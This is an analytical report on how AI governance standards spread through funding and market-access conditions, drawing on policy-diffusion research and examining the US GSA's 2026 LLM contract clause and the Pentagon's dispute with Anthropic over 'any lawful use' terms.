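# How AI governance standards spread through funding and market-access conditions

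## How a condition on money or access can spread a standard

An AI governance standard is a stated requirement that more than one organisation can follow for how developers build, test, secure, sell or use an AI system. Such a standard can become common practice without a law that binds everyone. Governments, cloud companies and large buyers control things that AI developers want, including contracts, advanced chips, computing power, research grants and entry to markets, and they can restrict these to developers who meet a requirement. Such a requirement is an access condition, and the body that sets it is a gatekeeper. Developers adopt a standard conditionally when they do so because a gatekeeper would otherwise withhold something they want.

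Governments attached conditions to money and access long before AI. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) describes how the US federal government got states to lower their speed limits and raise their drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. The European Union required the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe to adopt its rules before it admitted them. In AI, many of the conditions now in force concern data protection, the identity of customers or the permitted uses of a model, and fewer aim to prevent severe accidents. The mechanism works the same way whatever the requirement contains, so the wide spread of a requirement through such a condition is not evidence that it makes AI safer.

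### Four routes to a common standard

Suppose that within two years every large AI developer comes to follow the same practice. At least four different histories could lie behind this.

A general legal mandate binds everyone in a territory or trade, whether or not they want anything from the government. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation on them. This is a general mandate for a developer in Paris, but a developer in California could choose not to sell in Europe, so for that developer it works more like an access condition.

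An access condition proper binds only those who want what the gatekeeper has. In July 2025 a US executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that satisfy two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A company with no interest in federal customers can ignore it. (This condition concerns the content of a model's answers, not accidents.)

Voluntary adoption means adopting a standard because one judges it good or beneficial, when no gatekeeper is withholding anything. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities, in September 2023, when no law or buyer required one. Imitation means adopting a standard because respected or similar organisations have done so. For example, a start-up is imitating if it issues a "system card", a report on a model's tests and risks, because OpenAI and Anthropic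 do, without ever asking what the card achieves.

The routes are hard to tell apart from outside. OpenAI published a framework comparable to Anthropic's in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order of events is consistent with imitation, but equally consistent with the two companies reaching the same judgement on the merits, or with all three expecting that governments would soon ask for such frameworks. Expectation is especially hard to identify. Delmas and Toffel (2008), writing on environmental management, note that firms often adopt the international standard ISO 14001 in response to customer demand or in anticipation of it. A firm that adopts a standard before any customer has asked appears to have acted voluntarily, though it may have done so only because it expected to lose business otherwise.

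### Coercion, competition, learning and emulation

Political scientists have worked on this sorting problem for decades, because governments adopt one another's policies much as companies adopt one another's practices. The usual starting point is Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* (2006), which opens a symposium on why markets and democracy spread so widely in the late twentieth century. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 percent in 1980 to almost 60 percent in 2000. They call it diffusion when earlier choices elsewhere systematically affect what a government decides. Their null hypothesis is that each government decides independently. Even then, twenty governments may react in the same way to a fall in world prices, and twenty AI developers may add the same safeguard after a scandal, without looking at one another.

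Researchers distinguish four mechanisms by which policies spread. In *coercion*, a powerful party changes a weaker one's opportunities and constraints by using force, altering economic costs and benefits, or monopolising information. Most theorists of coercion assume that the weaker party would rather have resisted. The standard example is a loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that comes with policy conditions. *Competition* operates between rivals. A country cuts taxes or signs an investment treaty because its rivals have done so and would otherwise draw away capital and export customers. In *learning*, governments change their beliefs about what works based on evidence from others' choices, though the new beliefs may be false. In *emulation*, a government adopts a policy for what it signifies. It follows its peers or an expert community because the policy has come to seem appropriate,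 even where nobody can show that it will help.

Emulation can lead countries to sign a standard without then following it, even when they intend no deceit, and this matters for the AI cases. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang, who found that many countries ratified labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but that welfare spending then rose only in developed countries. The poorer signatories had adopted a norm that they lacked the means to carry out.

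Each mechanism also requires different evidence. According to Simmons and colleagues, a researcher arguing for coercion must identify the powerful party, show that it favoured the policy and show how it exerted influence. If the IMF is the suspected source of pressure, the adopters should be countries that depended heavily on its money. A researcher arguing for competition must link a country's decision to the decisions of its actual rivals; showing general exposure to world markets is not enough. In the symposium's study of bilateral investment treaties, developing countries were much more likely to sign when their closest competitors had signed. Countries that drew on IMF resources were also more likely to sign, so coercion remained a possible explanation, though competition was the strongest.

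Shipan and Volden measured four mechanisms in one study of the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000. They recorded when each city restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. They distinguish learning, in which a city considers another city's policy and its results, from imitation, their name for emulation, in which a city wants to resemble the other city. They measured the opportunity to learn by the share of the state's population already living under such a law, competition by the number of people in nearby cities without one, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had passed one.

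When Shipan and Volden tested imitation alone, a city whose nearest bigger neighbour had a restriction was three times as likely to adopt its own in a given year. When they put all the mechanisms into one model, the imitation coefficient fell by more than half, leaving odds about 1.6 times as high, because most of the apparent copying had been learning. When they predicted adoptions with a two-year lag, the imitation effect fell by nearly half again, whereas learning and competition each lost less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more readily and imitated less.

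This is probably the most useful result in the literature for anyone who sees AI companies adopt similar policies in quick succession and calls it copying. However, the learning measure records only the chance to learn, and Shipan and Volden acknowledge that it may also pick up some imitation and competition. Their evidence on coercion comes from states that discouraged city action, whereas an access condition encourages adoption. A state smoking law lowered the odds of a city law by 26 percent, and a state law that expressly barred local rules lowered them by 94 percent. These results show the power of a higher authority, but they don't measure the effect of a threat to withhold money.

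Nearly all of this research concerns governments, and some of it now covers their AI policies. The Bennett School's research project *The politics of AI governance*, for example, is about how such policies spread between countries. Unlike a country, a company can often take its business elsewhere, a difference that matters a good deal below.

### Why organisations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field resemble one another so closely. They argued that the state and the professions had overtaken market competition as the main cause, and named three pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate. Mimetic pressure arises under uncertainty, when organisations fall back on standard responses and copy others. Normative pressure comes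 from professionalisation, as people with the same training and certificates carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

Powell, who co-developed the theory, summarised it forty years later in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (2023), a lecture at the University of Bergen. He said that fierce competition on performance is enough to make organisations in the same niche alike. Where such competition is missing and the field is well structured, they may still converge if they answer to common regulators, if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or if professions are active among them. AI safety practice fits the condition of ambiguous success well. Developers compete hard on what their models can do, but nobody can yet measure with much confidence how far a given safety practice lowers the risk of a severe accident. Developers will therefore probably copy one another's safety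 practices a fair amount, whatever gatekeepers do.

The lecture also lists the objections that Powell would now raise as a reviewer of the original paper. The first is that coercive pressure sounds like "resource dependence", the older idea that an organisation complies with whoever controls the resources it needs. This may be a fair criticism of the paper's originality, but resource dependence describes access conditions well. The 1983 paper had already proposed, but did not test, hypotheses about dependence and about resources that come from few sources.

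Two other criticisms affect how to read the AI cases. The first is from Beckert (2010), who argues in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that the study of growing similarity is one-sided, because institutions also diverge. Gatekeepers with incompatible demands could easily make developers diverge, with some building for one set of customers and the rest for another. The second is that organisations may be similar only in form. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, credits the sociologists Meyer and Rowan with the claims that organisations come to share the same formal structures and that they decouple those structures from their productive work. A company may have the required policy, officer and annual report while its engineers carry on as before. Paper compliance occurs when a developer declares that it meets a standard but changes nothing to meet it.

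### Where access conditions fit

An access condition fits best under coercion in the political scientists' scheme and under coercive pressure in the sociologists', because a gatekeeper changes the incentives of a developer that needs what it controls. The fit is imperfect, partly because most people would not call it coercion when a buyer states its terms and a seller is free to decline. Some researchers also leave the category out. Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus on three broad mechanisms of diffusion (learning, emulation and competition). One reason to treat coercion separately, given in the paper *Policy Diffusion*, is that a powerful country or organisation enforces adoption, whereas in the other mechanisms policy makers react to one another's choices.

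Conditions are harder to distinguish from competition. Suppose a government department will buy AI services only from developers who let outsiders test their models. Company A agrees. Company B does not want to, but agrees because it would otherwise lose the contract to A. The pressure on B is vertical, because the department set the condition, but also horizontal, because B is competing with A. Gatekeepers generally rely on this competition, since a condition has little force if no rival is willing to meet it.

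One way to distinguish the effect of a condition from ordinary competition is to ask whether developer B would keep testing if the gatekeeper dropped the requirement but B's rivals kept the practice. If B would stop, the condition was the reason it tested. If B would continue because customers in general have come to expect outside testing, competition is now the reason. The buyer's size also matters. A small customer's request for testing is only a preference, because the developer can sell to somebody else. A customer becomes a gatekeeper to the extent that the developer has no equally good alternative, so the distinction is a matter of degree.

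Those who accept a condition may want it. Simmons and colleagues mention the argument that governments often take IMF loans because they want an outsider to impose the conditions, which helps them against opponents at home. A safety team that has failed to win an argument inside its company might welcome a demanding customer for the same reason.

### The external incentives model

The most developed account of how conditions work comes from research on European Union enlargement. *Governance by conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) drew on comparative case studies across many policy areas and found that an "external incentives model" best explained why candidate countries adopted EU rules. How well the conditions worked depended on their credibility and on the domestic cost of adopting the rules.

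Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, restate the model as a bargain. The EU offers a government a reward, anything from technical assistance to full membership, for adopting certain rules. The government accepts if the reward outweighs the burden of adopting them. If it declines or fails to meet the conditions, the EU typically withholds the reward without further punishment. In the model, acceptance is more likely when the reward is large and close in time and the conditions are clear, since vague ones lead governments to procrastinate or take the wrong measures. It is also more likely when the burden of adoption is small, including the political harm from offending groups that can block a reform, and when the government can't get a comparable reward elsewhere on easier terms.

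A condition is credible only if the target believes both that the EU will refuse the reward to countries that fail to meet it and that it will grant the reward to those that succeed. The less the EU needs a given country, the more believable its threat to refuse, but the more doubtful its promise to reward. A gatekeeper in AI faces the same tension. For example, an agency that depends on two or three developers will struggle to convince them that it would turn them away.

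Evidence from EU enlargement supports much of this model. Candidate countries adopted EU rules selectively until the EU offered them membership, after which its conditions became the main reason for adoption. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) studied 36 countries in the EU's eastern and Mediterranean neighbourhood from 1988 to 2004 and found strong effects on democracy where the EU offered the prospect of membership in return for political reform. The model fits less well after accession. Most of the new members came to comply with single-market rules better than the older ones, with Poland the main exception, although the model implied that compliance would fall once the EU could no longer refuse entry, and Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had observed that much of the earlier adoption was superficial. On democratic standards, the threat of sanctions lacked credibility and did little to stop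 backsliding, because all the other member states must agree that a breach has occurred before the EU can impose sanctions, so a single ally can block them.

A gatekeeper's leverage after the first payment seems to depend on what it can still withhold. It keeps some leverage when a contract comes up for renewal, but has very little once the developer has spent a grant.

### Comply, pretend or refuse

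The following sketch uses a few symbols to make the logic clearer. It adds the option of cheating to the bargain in the external incentives model. The sketch does not come from a published paper, and its numbers are invented.

A gatekeeper offers access worth *V* to a developer. Meeting the standard in earnest costs *C*. If the developer refuses, it still has its outside option, worth *U*: another customer, another chip supplier, another country. It can also pretend to comply. Pretending costs *F*, the price of the paperwork, and with probability *d* the gatekeeper detects the pretence and withdraws access. The developer's three choices then pay:

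- comply: V − C
- pretend: (1 − d)V − F
- refuse: U

The developer complies in earnest if V − C is at least as large as both U and (1 − d)V − F. In the base case, V = 100, C = 30, U = 40 and F = 5.

| Situation | Comply | Pretend | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, d = 0.2 | 70 | 75 | 40 | Pretend |
| Better detection, d = 0.4 | 70 | 55 | 40 | Comply |
| d = 0.4 and a better outside option, U = 75 | 70 | 55 | 75 | Refuse |
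| d = 0.2 but a larger prize, V = 200 | 170 | 155 | 40 | Comply |

When detection is weak, the developer files the paperwork without changing its practices. Doubling the chance of detection makes honest compliance the best choice. If a rival customer then offers business worth 75, the developer leaves. More inspection won't bring it back, because inspection makes pretending to comply less attractive but doesn't increase the value of complying.

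A developer does at least as well by complying as by pretending when V − C ≥ (1 − d)V − F, which simplifies to C ≤ dV + F. In the base case, this requires a detection probability of at least 0.25. As the last row shows, a larger prize can make up for weaker detection because the developer has more to lose. But if d is zero, V drops out, so a condition that nobody checks produces real compliance only where complying costs no more than faking it, however large the contract.

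The sketch leaves out several things that can reverse its answers. It assumes that a developer whose pretence fails ends up with nothing. If the developer can still take its outside option of 40, pretending at d = 0.4 yields 60 + 16 − 5 = 71, compared with 70 for honest compliance. A fine of 10 for false declarations would reduce the 71 to 67, making compliance the better choice again. The sketch also assumes that the gatekeeper keeps its word. If the developer expects to receive the contract only six times in ten after complying, the expected prize is 60, so compliance yields 30 and refusing, at 40, is better. With a vague condition, the developer cannot tell what C will be, and an inspector cannot easily determine whether a violation has occurred.

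For some developers, C is zero or negative because they already follow the standard or would gain from following it anyway. They accept the condition at once and appear in every count of adopters, but the condition has not changed their conduct. A gatekeeper whose suppliers are all of this kind has selected compliant companies without spreading the standard. Crediting the condition with an adoption requires some reason to think that the developer would not have followed the standard without it.

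### One version or two

So far the standard applies only within the gatekeeper's own business. Spillover is its use beyond the contracts, customers or places where the gatekeeper required it. A flow-down term can produce spillover by obliging a supplier to impose the same requirement on its own suppliers, though strictly each of them is still required to follow the standard. The more interesting case is a developer that extends the standard to customers who never asked for it.

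In many cases, a developer offers one version to everyone when extending the standard costs less than maintaining two versions. Suppose a separate version for a government customer costs 12 a year in duplicate testing, support and staff. If giving all customers the compliant version costs 8, everyone gets it. If it costs 20, the government gets its own version and other customers keep the existing one. Similar reasoning helps explain the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules through companies that sell worldwide.

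The two costs depend heavily on what the standard regulates. A requirement on how a developer trains a model is expensive to confine to one customer, because the developer would have to train a second model. Security measures around a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, protect every customer who uses that model. But a developer can usually set data storage locations, account identity checks and lists of permitted uses separately for each customer, and do so cheaply. Because so many current AI conditions concern settings like these, they are unlikely to spread far this way.

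The cost of extending a standard to all customers includes lost business as well as engineering time. Other customers may dislike the standard because it makes the product slower or stops it from doing something they want. If they would leave over the change, the developer has good reason to pay for two versions.

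## The US government's contract clause for buying language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other US federal agencies, and some state and local governments, buy goods and services. On 19 October 2026 it put into effect clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation (GSAR), which applies to contracts that supply large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies have to accept the clause to sell an LLM through GSA, which makes it an access condition. Most of it concerns protecting government data and the accuracy of a model's answers, and very little relates to severe accidents.

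GSA published a draft on 6 March, a revision on 17 June and the final version on 28 September. Sellers objected to both earlier texts. The three versions offer an unusual chance to compare what a gatekeeper first wanted with what it settled for. GSA issued the final version as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulation that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

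### From an executive order to a contract term

The clause's most political terms go back to Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", the order on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality mentioned above. President Trump signed it in July 2025. The order binds agencies, so its requirements reach developers only through contracts. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued guidance on the order. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) recounts that the guidance set documentation and disclosure duties for AI contractors and directed agencies to revise their procurement policies. GSA's clause followed from that guidance.

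The big developers gained access to federal buyers before they learned the detailed terms. In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue from which agencies order. A GSA official said at the time that the agency was looking for "freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, but GSA did not circulate a draft clause until January 2026.

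The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required sellers to make "commercial efforts" to follow "Unbiased AI Principles". Under these principles, the system had to be truthful and a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". In June GSA removed the reference to diversity but made the rest more specific. Sellers could not intentionally introduce partisan judgements through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), system prompts (a seller's standing instructions to a model) or their choice of training data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that this wording covered firms that only configure somebody else's model.

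The September version drops nearly all of this. Sellers must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Two parts of the older requirement remain. Sellers must provide documentation and testing methods for "unbiased AI principles" on request, though the clause no longer lists any such principles. The government may also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content".

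GSA could hardly have removed everything, because the executive order still binds the agencies that buy the models. The headline of Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. She said the cuts showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could use it to exclude a vendor whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text reduced officials' room for political pressure but did not eliminate it.

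What remains of the neutrality requirement is so vague that it will probably lead vendors to write documents more than to change their models. That could change if an agency starts canceling orders because of its test results.

### What changed between March and September

| Term | March draft | June revision | September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and handles government data |
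| Non-US components | Banned | Sellers must "maximize" use of US-run models; incidental foreign parts allowed | "Maximize" rule stays |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned | Law firms disagree | Unclear |
| Government's licence to use the model | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and scope of work in the contract | A licence remains |
| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles" | Same principles, in more technical detail | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |
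| Incident notices | 72 hours, for any confirmed or suspected incident | 72 hours, including incidents at third parties | 72 hours, for incidents that may affect government data |
| Government testing | Allowed at any time | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suspension of use | Until the seller fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Seller's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap, with the percentage left blank | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

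The ban on non-US components was probably impossible to obey. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents government contractors, objected in *FINAL Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) that even American AI companies use global cloud infrastructure, foreign training data, developers abroad and open-source components from international communities. The replacement requires sellers to use, as much as they can, models that are free of foreign control and developed and run by US-based companies.

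According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, sellers must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. A developer that adapts a model to the EU's AI Act would probably have to report this to its American customer. This rule requires only disclosure, but it shows how one government's conditions can make another's more burdensome to meet.

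The bar on refusals was the most important term for safety in the March draft, and it would have weakened developers' safeguards. Developers publish usage policies that forbid certain uses of a model, and they build systems that refuse such requests. Under the draft, a system could not refuse to produce an output because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies". The draft stated that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. On a natural reading, developers could keep refusals trained into the model but would have to remove filters added on top of it for policy reasons. The draft also gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", wording close to the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic (see the next section).

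The broad licence was gone by June, but sources disagree on whether GSA had also removed the bar on refusals. Letson and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, list the bar among the provisions that GSA left largely unchanged in June. Another law firm, Wiley, reports in *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (Mondaq, 2026) that GSA removed it. Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk mentions such a bar in the September version, which is weak evidence that it has gone.

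GSA narrowed the duty to report incidents and reduced duplicate reporting. Many sellers already report to FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use. Those reports now meet the requirement if they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives them at the same time. This account comes from a comparison of the June and September texts on Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' articles.

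The government can now suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the drafts allowed this only until the seller dealt with performance issues. This change is worse for sellers, but their financial risk is now smaller because there is a limit on what they owe for decommissioning costs, which are what an agency spends to take a system out of service. If an agency terminates a $400,000 order for cause, the seller owes at most $100,000 of these costs, whereas the March draft set no limit.

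Only a few terms relate to the risk of severe accidents. Sellers must tell the government about any material change that reduces a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" within seven days of identifying it, a duty that has remained since the March draft. The government's tests may also cover "safety", which the March draft left undefined. (A later section covers GSA's work with CAISI, the government's AI testing office.) The March draft did not require anyone to test for dangerous capabilities or to protect model weights from theft, and law firms and reporters describe no later change that adds either requirement.

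### Flow-down for a small firm

Many companies that sell AI to the government did not build the model inside their product, so GSA relies on flow-down to reach model developers that have no contract with the government.

A hypothetical fifteen-person firm sells an agency a tool that summarises benefit applications. The tool sends each application to an LLM that a large developer runs on its own servers. The clause applies because the LLM is a material feature of the tool and receives government data. In September, GSA expressly included LLM-enabled document tools. If the firm only used a chatbot for its own bookkeeping, the clause would automatically drop out of the contract.

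The firm first promises to protect the data. Neither the firm nor the developer may use the applications to train or improve a model unless the contract expressly allows it. The firm must keep them separate from other customers' data, hold them on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised services unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise, and delete them when the contract ends. Deletion includes copies such as backups, search indexes and the weights of any model the firm fine-tuned for the agency.

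The firm must also meet several deadlines, which Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) sets out. It must give 30 days' written notice before replacing the model. If the developer announces that it is retiring the model, the firm has five business days from the announcement to pass this on. The firm must report a security incident within 72 hours of discovery, and a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of actually knowing about it.

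The firm can't keep most of these promises alone. It doesn't know whether the developer has suffered a breach, plans an update or has altered the model to suit a foreign government, so it needs a contract that requires the developer to tell it in time. The firm must use its best efforts to vet the developer beforehand. It must also pass down the applicable terms of the clause, because the developer designs or runs the model and handles government data while doing so. To show that it has done all this, the firm can provide the terms it passed down, a signed statement from the developer and existing evidence such as a FedRAMP authorisation or an audit report.

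If the developer refuses, the firm cannot insist, because it accounts for a tiny share of the developer's sales. It could look for a cloud company that offers the same model on terms that satisfy the clause, or switch to another developer. It could also download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained weights, and run it on authorised servers. The developer would then not handle the applications, so there would be no reason to apply the data terms to it. However, the foreign-control terms would still be passed down if only the weights were public, because GSA exempted only fully open models, whose developers also publish their code and training data, and other open-source components.

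If none of this works, the firm loses the sale or signs anyway. A firm that signs is responsible for complying with the clause even though it doesn't control the model, and it risks having the order suspended or terminated. A false statement of compliance could also expose it to a claim under the False Claims Act (explained in the section on defence contractors).

Flow-down therefore puts the most pressure on the party with the least bargaining power. It can still work, because a developer that turns away one small reseller may have to turn away all of them and lose a good part of the federal market. Each large developer will probably write one set of government terms and offer it to resellers without negotiation.

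### What sellers asked for and what they got

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Several of the largest companies focused on flow-down, which at that stage depended on a company's role. GSA had defined four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own terms, which applied even to companies that never saw government data. Nvidia argued that a publisher of open models could not meet such terms and that the rule would shut open models out of federal contracts. Palantir called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports both objections. PSC (2026), a trade body for government contractors, also called the obligations on open-weight developers unworkable, though it welcomed the narrower licence.

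GSA moved much closer to Nvidia's position. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had written that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and in the September version flow-down applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. That version also shows Tillipman's influence. At a listening session in July, she proposed a test for which records of AI use deserve protection: whether the information comes from government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether records taken together reveal this even if no single one does. The September version's definition of "government usage context" closely matches her test.

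Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, arguing that the agency had no authority to issue a governmentwide one, but GSA went ahead. GSA also kept the clause's priority over sellers' own terms of service, which sellers had disputed since the spring. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes this priority as a break from about a decade of GSA trying to match commercial software terms. A second JD Supra article, *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, questions whether the agency could depart from customary commercial practice without a waiver. In September GSA added that the clause supplements rather than replaces its standard commercial terms, but the clause still overrides a seller's agreement where the two conflict.

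Some companies warned that they might pursue government contracts outside GSA. Doing so would free them from GSA's terms on data, notices and suspension, but not from the neutrality policy behind those terms, because Executive Order 14319 also applies to other agencies' purchases.

### Did the clause change what developers do?

The history of the drafts suggests that sellers have influenced the clause at least as much as it has influenced them so far. Most of the terms that changed became easier to meet. One explanation is bargaining power, since only a handful of companies make the leading models the government wants. The other is that GSA learned from the comments that its drafts were badly designed. The ban on foreign components fits the second explanation better, because hardly any seller could have complied at any price. The evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

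The ban on training with government data, the requirement that was weakened least, was also easy for the big developers to meet. OpenAI had announced in March 2023 that it would stop training on data from its API customers unless they opted in. For a company with such a policy, the clause mainly turns an existing practice into a contractual obligation. It may have more effect on smaller sellers that had never asked what their model supplier did with the data.

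Conditional adoption would be easier to see if a developer gave ordinary business customers something from the clause that they had lacked, such as 30 days' notice of a model change. There is no good evidence yet that any developer has done so. At the start of December 2026, the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, and GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule only with an update scheduled for 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Developers have kept selling to the government. In late October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give government customers 40 percent off usage-based prices for Claude. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) describes the prices and sales channels and reports no change to Anthropic's general commercial terms.

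Spillover to commercial customers may be small. Anthropic's earlier $1 offer to the government already listed "Claude for Government" separately from "Claude for Enterprise", so at least one developer has a product to which it can confine the data rules at low cost. The seven-day notice is more likely to affect commercial customers. Someone has to test updates to find those that make a model less truthful or weaken its safeguards, and this testing can also benefit commercial customers if they use the same model as the government. The developer could still send the notice only to its government customers.

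## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. A developer that accepts this term can no longer forbid the military any lawful use of its models. Anthropic, which already supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, insisted on keeping two prohibitions. The government then stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to cut it off from other customers. Hegseth's condition does not require developers to guard against severe accidents. It also loosens the limits on how a customer may use AI, whereas most access conditions tighten them.

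### The contract and the two prohibitions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail, and neither side contested most of its account. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

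Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. However, Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

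In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January made the demand a rule for all suppliers.

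On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the demand. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems. He would also bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that the country needed it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

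### Who should decide

The Pentagon's central argument was that a private company should not hold a veto over lawful military decisions. According to MeriTalk, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a vendor which reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders stated in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander with minutes to act would have good reason to object to such a requirement.

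Anthropic refused on grounds of reliability and rights. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

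The reliability argument justifies a warning better than it justifies a contractual ban. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it and could judge its reliability for itself, although Anthropic probably knows more about how its models fail. The argument would also no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. The surveillance argument is harder for the Pentagon to answer, because a promise to obey the law doesn't close gaps in the law. However, the usual remedy is legislation, and many people who share Anthropic's worry might still not want a supplier to fill those gaps.

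### The measures of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Several agencies cut off access to Claude the same day.

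Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws, Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On 9 March Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal court in California and the FASCSA designation in the appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit).

| Measure | What it barred | Position in late November 2026 |
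|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Blocked by permanent injunction |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked by permanent injunction |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Supply by Anthropic to national security systems | Blocked by permanent injunction |
| Designation under FASCSA | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and contract work | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

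### Two courts, two laws

In a preliminary injunction of 26 March, Lin (2026) suspended the measures challenged in California but left the Pentagon free to move to other AI providers. She wrote in the accompanying ruling that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case.

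On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fall under Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. In her view, a supplier that argues openly over contract terms is not engaging in sabotage or subversion.

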